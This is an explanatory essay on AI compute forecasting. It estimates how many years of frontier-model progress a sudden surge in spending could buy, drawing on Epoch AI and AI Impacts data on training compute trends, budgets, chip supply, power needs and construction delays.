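# How many years of AI progress a sudden surge in spending could buy

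## The argument that money alone buys only a few years

Developers train large AI models by having computers work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Since about 2012, developers have put steeply rising amounts of computing into successive models, and the models have become more capable. Epoch AI, in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Computing costs money, which raises the question of how far a spending surge could push the field ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A spending surge here means a rise in AI spending well above its existing trend, completed within a few years at most. It might come from a government crash programme, or from investors who all decide at once that AI is worth far more than they had thought.

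One common argument is that a surge would buy less than its size suggests. Suppose each leading developer spends $1 billion on its largest model, and one of them suddenly has $100 billion for a single model. At unchanged prices, it can buy a hundred times as much computing as its rivals. But according to Epoch AI, the computing used by the largest language models has been growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 125 in three years. At that rate, the rivals would reach the same scale in just under three years without any surge.

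### The quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers can estimate it from the hardware. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) assumes that the cards ran at a third of their rated speed and estimates about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. It also counts the operations directly from the model's design and gets 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

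Numbers of this size are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold rise, for example, is two orders of magnitude. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, between seven and eight orders of magnitude more than AlexNet.

A frontier training run is the largest one completed anywhere by a given date. The trend is the past growth rate of frontier runs, projected forward. Because this growth is exponential, people state it as a yearly factor ("fivefold a year") or a doubling time.

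Better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given result. If a new technique needs only a quarter of the operations, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can match an earlier run of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency developers have gained from better methods since some reference date. The early form of the argument is based on training compute alone.

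### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is the fullest treatment of the idea of measuring a jump in years. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected historical case studies, from ships and bridges to explosives, to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. In its example of the method, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

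AI Impacts (2019) points out that, because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has had no discontinuity. The size of a discontinuity is the distance above the trend line on the day the new thing appears.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and uses "substantial" for both. It leaves jumps of less than ten years off its list. The researchers also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-formed trend, because when data are sparse a point can land far above a fitted line without being surprising.

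Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased message speed by about 2,000 years of progress. AlexNet's improvement in error rate amounted to less than ten years of progress, at least when measured against the previous two years of competition results. Of the 38 trends in the collection, 20 contained a substantial discontinuity, though the researchers had searched for discontinuous cases and treat the share as a loose upper bound.

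The number of years a jump in progress represents can depend heavily on the trend fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if earlier growth was exponential, but 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, with the growth rate itself rising.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts lists outcomes that a discontinuity in progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make more likely. One is a party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which AI Impacts suggests arguably requires a large discontinuity, so the size of a jump matters. The report also considers whether more hardware might bring outsized gains. If it did, the report argues, developers would already be using a great deal of hardware by the time they came near AGI, and a jump would require the opportunity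 to open suddenly. A spending surge would be an opening of that kind, so it is worth working out how many years of progress it could buy.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount.
2. A spending surge is bounded. Even a very rich government or company can raise the compute of a frontier run by only a few orders of magnitude.
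3. The existing trend is already steep, and covers an order of magnitude in a year or two.
4. Therefore the surge is worth only a few years of trend, meaning the time the existing trend would need to produce the same gain.

The mathematics is short. Write *C* for training compute. Premise 1 then amounts to

capability = *a* + *b* log *C*

where *a* is a constant and *b* sets how much each order of magnitude adds. A surge that multiplies compute by *S* adds *b* log *S*. A trend that multiplies compute by *g* every year adds *b* log *g* a year. Dividing the first by the second cancels *b*:

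years of trend = log *S* / log *g*

In the opening example, spending surges by 2 orders of magnitude (a hundredfold), and fivefold annual growth adds 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so the surge is equivalent to 2 / 0.70, or 2.9 years of growth. This calculation doesn't require knowing how much capability an order of magnitude adds.

The division would give the same date whatever curve connected compute to capability, because it only finds when the trend reaches a given amount of compute. Premise 1 affects how to interpret the result. AI Impacts measures a jump against past progress, and on a logarithmic curve each order of magnitude of compute adds the same amount of capability, so three years of future compute growth would bring three years' worth of progress at the past rate. If the curve steepens, as it would past a capability threshold (a level of ability beyond which a small further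 gain has a much larger effect), the same compute growth could bring many more years' worth of progress at that rate.

### The trillion-dollar calculation

An early quantitative version of this argument appeared in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Sempere had reviewed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and estimated a roughly 10% chance that a given technology undergoes a "large and robust" discontinuity. He raised the figure to 30% for AI, and gave as a possible reason that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, may have been a discontinuity.

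One commenter objected that OpenAI had noticed that language models improve regularly with scale, had spent more to see whether the pattern would hold, and found that it did. The commenter thought any jump produced this way would be a jump in resources, which is quite different from a jump in technology because spending can be modelled, and modelling it shows that a big jump is unlikely. Another reader answered that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities had come from such jumps in resources. This reader added that Ajeya Cotra's forecasting report on AI mostly assumed that no such jump would happen, without examining whether any major actor was secretly running an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project (the American crash programme that built the first atomic bombs) or would be open to one.

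The objector replied by supposing that the United States had been running a Manhattan Project for AI for the past five years and finished it tomorrow. The project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of current projects. At the pace in OpenAI's "AI and Compute", an increase of that size takes slightly under four years. The objector doubted that it would qualify as even a small discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

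Subtracting the project's five years from the answer would count them twice. The answer compares the trillion-dollar project with the $100 million projects of the time when it finishes, so the baseline already includes whatever progress the rest of the field made in the meantime.

OpenAI had published the trend in May 2018. Its researchers fitted a line through well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail for an estimate. From 2012 on, the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing roughly tenfold each year and more than 300,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given sevenfold growth over the same period. The researchers tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data-centre capacity, because they thought it was the measure most likely to correlate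 with how powerful the best models are.

They credited part of the growth to specialised chips that perform more operations per dollar, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The yardstick therefore already included rapidly rising budgets, so a surge buys extra years only with the money it adds beyond them.

A 10,000-fold surge equals about 13.3 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take 45 months, or about 3.8 years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, which adds less than two months to the total. Errors in the compute estimates also matter little, because OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three, and a threefold error corresponds to about five months of growth at this pace.

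The pace matters far more. OpenAI later added older data and found that from 1959 to 2012 compute had doubled only about every two years. Here are the same surges against both speeds:

| Rise in compute | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years of trend, doubling every 3.4 months | Years of trend, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 100-fold | 2 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
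| 10,000-fold | 4 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 26.6 |

A hundredfold surge in spending would pass AI Impacts' ten-year mark when measured against the older trend, but both that surge and the trillion-dollar project fall far short against the 2018 trend. A ten-year jump at the 2018 rate takes about 35 doublings, or a factor of roughly 40 billion. Starting from $100 million, it would cost around $4 quintillion, tens of thousands of times the world's annual economic output.

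Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* develops a later, more detailed version of the thought experiment. It supposes that the American government pools private computing resources and invests a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. It concludes that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only about 500 times that used for the largest model when the paper was written.

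### What each premise needs

The commenter's four orders of magnitude were in dollars, while the trend was in operations. Converting directly from one to the other assumes that the last dollar of a trillion buys as much compute as the first. Testing premise 2 therefore requires estimating how large a surge anyone could pay for, and how much usable compute the money would buy and when.

Premise 3 depends on which trend is used. The 3.4-month doubling did not last. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Slower compute growth makes a surge worth more years, but algorithmic progress has the opposite effect. If methods improve while compute grows, effective compute rises faster than training compute, so a surge that buys only hardware is worth fewer years.

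Premise 1 has to be judged by evidence about capability itself, namely whether scores on tests and real tasks rise by steady amounts as compute multiplies, and what developers gained when one of them jumped well ahead in compute. The commenter who raised the Manhattan Project argued that a model could follow the trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and still show a sudden improvement in reasoning or writing code. The objector agreed that the argument did not cover those other measures.

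Step 4 gives a number of years. Concluding from this that a surge would be a small event also requires assuming that no capability threshold lies within those years and that progress continues at its old rate after the surge.

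## Sizing the surge and turning money into compute

A training run can suddenly get larger if the whole industry spends more, if one developer spends more while its rivals carry on as before, or if a developer keeps its budget but puts more of its computing into a single run. In late 2026 the industry as a whole has little room left for a sudden jump in spending, but a single run could still grow a great deal.

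### Total spending

The usual yardsticks for a crash programme are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. In its 2025 estimate of a national AI project, Epoch AI put the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during Apollo, which would now be $244 billion a year.

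Private companies have already passed both. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of US GDP, three times Apollo's share and well above the 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the figures cover spending worldwide and include some warehouses and offices. They also leave out xAI and four smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

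A hundredfold rise would take the five companies' spending to $75 trillion a year, more than twice the output of the United States. Even a tenfold rise would absorb about a quarter of that output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and reports that it already consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. A determined government might double or triple the total for a few years. Tripling it would cost about 7% of US GDP, though part of the rise would happen anyway on the existing trend, since Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

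### One developer's budget

A single developer starts from a smaller base. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives its spending for all of 2023 as $433 million. Anthropic's annual spending has therefore risen about ninetyfold, but this took three years and started from an amount that is tiny by the industry's current standards.

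No developer can repeat that starting from its current computing capacity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal in peak speed to one Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) built for AI. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was 10% to 15% of all the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide. If OpenAI had acquired all the rest, its capacity would have grown seven- to tenfold. Combined, the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) would have had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. In its national-project estimate, Epoch AI had put the gain from this kind of pooling at four to five times.

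This room shrinks every year because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. They double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, neither could grow much faster than the world's total stock of chips.

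### One training run

Developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final run that produces a finished model, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research computing spending that went to the final runs of released models at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to these runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Each figure covers all the models a company released over roughly a year, so its largest single run took a smaller share.

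These are the newest shares of spending available. Final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research, and the rest went to serving users.

The largest publicly described training run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI called the run its largest so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that it was the company's first run on that many GPUs (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). Nvidia's chief executive said the chips were Grace Blackwell models (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were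 used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026).

OpenAI has not published the run's training compute, but the hardware allows an estimate:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic capacity that goes into training. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A longer run, more chips or a faster number format would raise the figure. A reasonable starting point for late 2026 is therefore 1 to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, though this could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's overview of its data still lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known run. Anthropic and Google may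 have trained something larger than Astra without disclosing it.

Denain and Wu assume an hour on an H100-class chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At those prices, 100 days on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s would cost $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, or 2% to 4% of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. The table compares Astra with what larger pools of chips could do in a run of the same length.

| Chips used for the run | H100-equivalents | Size relative to GPT-6 Astra |
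|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 250,000 | 1 |
| Largest known data centre, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 7 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2026, if they quadruple again | 7 million | 28 |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide, end of 2026, if they triple again | 48 million | 190 |

The data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and its size comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The growth rates in the last two rows are those Epoch AI expected in May 2026.

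A run a hundred times the size of Astra would need about half of the world's AI chips for 100 days, with no increase in total spending. Nobody could assemble that many chips commercially, because their owners use them to serve customers and run their own experiments. A government with emergency powers might be able to assemble some of them. OpenAI could do a run ten times the size of Astra on its own by the end of 2026 if it devoted about a third of its capacity to the run for three months.

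### A national project, line by line

Epoch AI's estimate for a national project is the most explicit public calculation of how much compute a surge in spending could buy. It covers three years of spending at the Apollo program's rate, with all the hardware used for one training run.

| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $244 billion | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with chips improving 30% a year | × 3.99 | $974 billion at first-year prices |
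| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Price-performance | × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | × 100 days | 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Utilisation | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | × 2 | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |

The factor of 3.99 is the sum of 1, 1.3 and 1.3 squared, because each year's money buys 30% more computing capacity than the previous year's. The third year therefore supplies 42% of the total capacity. If that year's chips arrived too late for a run that had to finish by the end of 2027, the compute available would fall to about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

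Price-performance means the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. The figure in the table equals paying about $45,000 for each H100. The assumed improvement of 30% a year has turned out to be cautious, because Epoch AI now measures 49% a year since 2023. Using 49% would raise the result by nearly a fifth. But price-performance barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so a surge just before a new generation arrives buys much less compute than one just after.

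Utilisation of 40% is harder to defend. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% on the export version of the H100, which has slower connections between chips. They assume at most 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because so much of the time goes into generating attempts. A run that spent half its chip time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest at 40% would average 25%, cutting the yield by more than a third. The doubling in the last row also requires training in a format that stores each number in eight bits instead of sixteen. Only one of the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Denain and Wu examined was trained that way.

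A developer can double training compute without any new chips by training for 200 days instead of 100. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But the developer has to wait longer for the model, and better chips and methods appear in the meantime.

Epoch AI also estimated the available compute from the supply side. It started with the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, and added projected purchases averaging $230 billion a year. The total was equivalent to 27 million H100s, which it converted into about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP over 100 days. At the other method's 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million H100s would give only about 1.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> would take about 65% utilisation. The paper's headline figure of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> is close to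 the corrected number, so the error has little effect on its conclusion.

In Epoch AI's scenario, the government hardly raises total spending, because the project's budget of $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion in purchases that American companies would have made anyway. The training run is larger because the project pools hardware that would otherwise have been spread among competitors and used mostly for other purposes. Epoch AI estimated the resulting lead at about two years, though the figure depends on which trend it is measured against.

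The industry has since outgrown the scenario. The five companies' spending for 2026 is about three times the project's yearly budget. They held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, the five companies will end the year with well over the 27 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for the whole country by late 2027.

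The same method gives a rule of thumb for late 2026: about $9 billion buys enough hardware and supporting equipment for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic. This assumes that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since Epoch AI made its estimate. The figure is higher for a real site, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or nearly $15 billion for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At these prices, a run a hundred times the size of Astra would need $0.8 trillion to $1.3 trillion of new equipment, about as much as the five companies will spend in a year. The owner could use the equipment or rent it out for several more years afterwards.

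### The power figure

Epoch AI estimated that the project, sized at 27 million H100s, would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), a little more than New York City uses on average, and concluded that power would not hold it back. In a footnote, it assumed that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, cooling and other overheads add 10%, chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and utilisation is 0.4.

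The last input looks like a mistake. Utilisation of 40% means that the chips do 40% of the arithmetic they could, not that they draw 40% of their maximum power. A chip that is moving data or waiting for other chips still consumes electricity, and the site needs a supply that can cover its peaks. Without the factor of 0.4, the project needs 18.5 GW. The true draw would be somewhat lower, since chips seldom run at full power during training.

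As a check, OpenAI's own data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 27 million of them would need 29 GW. If the project's chips were on average two years newer, and efficiency improved by 40% a year as Epoch AI assumed, the requirement would fall to about 15 GW, which is still twice the published figure.

The correction matters most for a run at a single site. Epoch AI argued that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027, with 8.8 GW of capacity, could supply the project, and that earlier builders had concentrated about 10 GW of generation in a small region. A need of 15 to 18 GW exceeds both, so the project would have to divide the run among several sites, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes as less efficient than training in one data centre. However, Epoch AI's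 *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027, so a pooled project would take over most of a supply that companies were already arranging.

### Prices, construction and test runs

Epoch AI's estimate left out the effect of the project's own demand on chip prices. The leading developers' demand has already shown this effect on a smaller scale. As OpenAI and Anthropic hurried to secure more capacity in 2026, the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI. At that price, a fixed budget buys 23% less computing. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025. A sudden surge would raise prices more, because chip factories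 cannot expand within months, so part of the extra money would go into paying more for the same chips.

The time between the decision to spend and the availability of the compute is the delivery delay. It grows with the size of the purchase, as larger orders run into slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Delay |
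|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold rise in investment adds about a year to lead times, though Epoch AI says the increase could be as little as four months. Builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a site of that size typically takes one to two years.

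Measured construction times for the largest sites fit the table. Epoch AI now puts the usual time to build a one-gigawatt data centre at 2.1 years, and its individual cases, some of them projections, range from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so these figures exclude the time needed to choose a site, arrange finance and get approvals. A government could shorten some of these stages by decree.

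Frontier training runs are growing fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 25 over two years. A run a hundred times larger than today's would therefore be only four times above the trend if it took two years to prepare. This means that how the money is used matters as much as the amount. Taking over existing chips can provide compute within months, but the stock of chips limits how much. Spending on new data centres and factories can raise that limit, but it takes years, during which everyone else catches up.

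Developers also need time to learn how to use the new hardware. Before a very large run, they do a series of smaller ones to check that a method still works as the scale increases and that thousands of machines can work together without constant failures. Epoch AI lists this as a weakness of its own estimate and suggests that these preparations help explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and human effort than expected. Extra money can pay for more experiments at once, but developers must still wait when the design of one run depends on the result of the last. OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation except GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, and each of those increases took years.

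### Jones's forecast of hundredfold larger projects

Actual spending may also fall short of the ceiling. In 2020, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, Andy Jones asked in *Are we in an AI overhang?* whether the field already had the means to build far more powerful systems and had not noticed. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

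Jones used an estimate that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so Jones argued that they could easily afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought would take much longer to reach the market. With cheaper hardware, the same money could buy more computing. The usual cost estimate for GPT-3 came to about $1,000 for a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while consumer graphics cards could in theory deliver the same for $25.

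Jones considered the possible obstacles and found that most could be overcome. There seemed to be enough text to train on, and even a model a thousand times larger would be cheap to run compared with paying people. Hardware was a more serious concern. GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at once could exhaust the supply, and manufacturers could not raise production much in a few months. Networking was also a concern, because connecting 500 chips was a solved problem in 2020 but connecting 500,000 might require new methods that would take longer than a few months to test.

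Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase, and Jones conceded that his post looked "shrill" in hindsight. He still thought a tenfold increase within 18 months was possible, but a hundredfold one very unlikely. He explained that GPT-3 had changed his own expectations enormously, and that he had mistaken his unusual reaction for a typical one. In his view, budgets could still support vastly larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled them was much harder than he had assumed.

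The larger model was GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Brockman told Stratechery that it had finished training around August 2022, about two years after Jones's post. It came from OpenAI, which already believed in scaling, rather than from the richer companies whose budgets Jones had counted. A commenter on the post had expected this, arguing that Google's research groups did not believe that making simple models larger would lead to general intelligence, and that money could not make up for that lack of conviction.

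When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Such disbelief is rare among the leading companies in 2026, and capital is easier to find. Wachter and Wachter's figures for the five largest spenders add up to $2.2 trillion for 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Investors still have good reason to avoid a single enormous bet, because the return is uncertain and an overestimate becomes more expensive with every order of magnitude. Epoch AI expects them to raise spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the results before continuing.

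## Choosing the trend to divide by

Whatever a surge pays for, it ends in a training run some multiple of today's largest. Call that multiple *M*, and let *g* be the factor by which frontier runs ordinarily grow each year. The conversion into years is then

years of trend = ln *M* / ln *g*

This is the same division as in the original argument, written with natural logarithms. It ignores the delivery delay. If the compute takes *d* years to arrive, ordinary growth multiplies the frontier by *g*<sup>*d*</sup> in the meantime, and only what remains of the multiple counts as a lead:

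net lead = (ln *M* − *d* ln *g*) / ln *g*

The expression simplifies to years of trend minus *d*, so each year of delay shortens the lead by one year, however fast the trend is.

With growth of 4.5 times a year, a hundredfold jump is worth 3.1 years of trend (the natural logarithm of 100, 4.61, divided by that of 4.5, 1.50). If the jump takes two years to deliver, the ordinary frontier will have grown twentyfold by then, so the surge will be about five times ahead, or 1.1 years. If it takes three years, almost none of the lead will remain. A tenfold jump that takes two years would arrive half a year behind the trend.

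Extra spending gains fewer years than the formula for years of trend suggests, because bigger orders take longer to fill. If the trend is growth of 4.5 times a year, each further tenfold increase in spending adds 1.5 years of trend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it also adds a year of waiting, which leaves a net gain of half a year. If the extra wait is four months, the net gain is 1.2 years.

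As with the trillion-dollar project, nothing should come off when *M* already compares the new run with rivals' runs on the day of completion.

### Current growth and its parts

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Across that interval, a hundredfold jump in compute equals 2.6 to 3.3 years of growth.

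The growth has come from larger budgets, better price-performance and longer runs. In the interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Filan noted that compute was growing fourfold a year and hardware efficiency only 35% a year, and took the first rate to be about twelve times the second. Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, recommended comparing them in orders of magnitude, since the factors multiply. Fourfold growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and 35% growth is a little over 0.12, so compute was growing about five times as fast. Sevilla attributed most of the difference to greater willingness to spend, with smaller contributions from longer runs and number formats with fewer bits.

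Newer measurements give a similar split. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If the cost of a run covers the time it occupies the chips, the 3.5 already includes the effect of longer runs, and the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from using more expensive sets of chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the same three components with somewhat different values.

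| Source of growth | Recent measurements, factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Epoch AI's 2025 projection, factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the chips in use | 2.5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| All three multiplied | 5.2 | 0.72 | 4.4 |

The table is only approximate because its figures cover different periods. In it, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth, less than the third that Epoch AI gives for the period since 2018. Three-quarters of the growth still requires more spending, either on more chips or on more time using them.

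Longer runs will probably soon stop adding to growth, because a developer who starts a very long run will lose to one who starts later with better tools. Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of human DNA, where a project that began years later with newer technology finished first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make sense, and that the trend will reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, fivefold annual growth falls to 3.6. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected growth of around 2.5 to 3 times a year once runs stop getting longer. At that pace, a hundredfold jump would equal between four and five years of growth.

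### Which models to count

Even the past growth rate depends on the models included. In its study of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted several trends:

| Models and period | Growth per year | Years of trend in a hundredfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| All notable language models, from 2017 | 9.5-fold | 2.0 |
| Models among the ten largest at release, from 2010 | 5.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Language models among the ten largest of their kind, from mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 2.9 |
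| Models among the ten largest at release, after 2018, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 4.2-fold | 3.2 |
| The same, with both AlphaGo systems | 3.3-fold | 3.9 |

The 9.5-fold rate is a poor choice for this purpose because language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of the time and spent several years catching up. The two AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go and used most of their compute to simulate games, distort the trend in the opposite direction. They were unusually large for around 2017, which makes later growth look slower. Without these cases, the estimated growth rates are similar. Epoch AI also checked its preferred range of four- to fivefold growth by projecting forward from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Fourfold growth gave 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and fivefold growth gave 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, compared with an estimate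 of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4 itself.

Growth over the past two years is harder to measure because Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. If GPT-6 Astra used 1 to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, compute in the largest known training run has grown only 3.1- to 3.7-fold a year since GPT-4. Outside estimates for other models are similar. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of early 2026, assuming a cluster equal to 200,000 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation for three months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for 2026 and expects 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028, or growth of just under fourfold a year.

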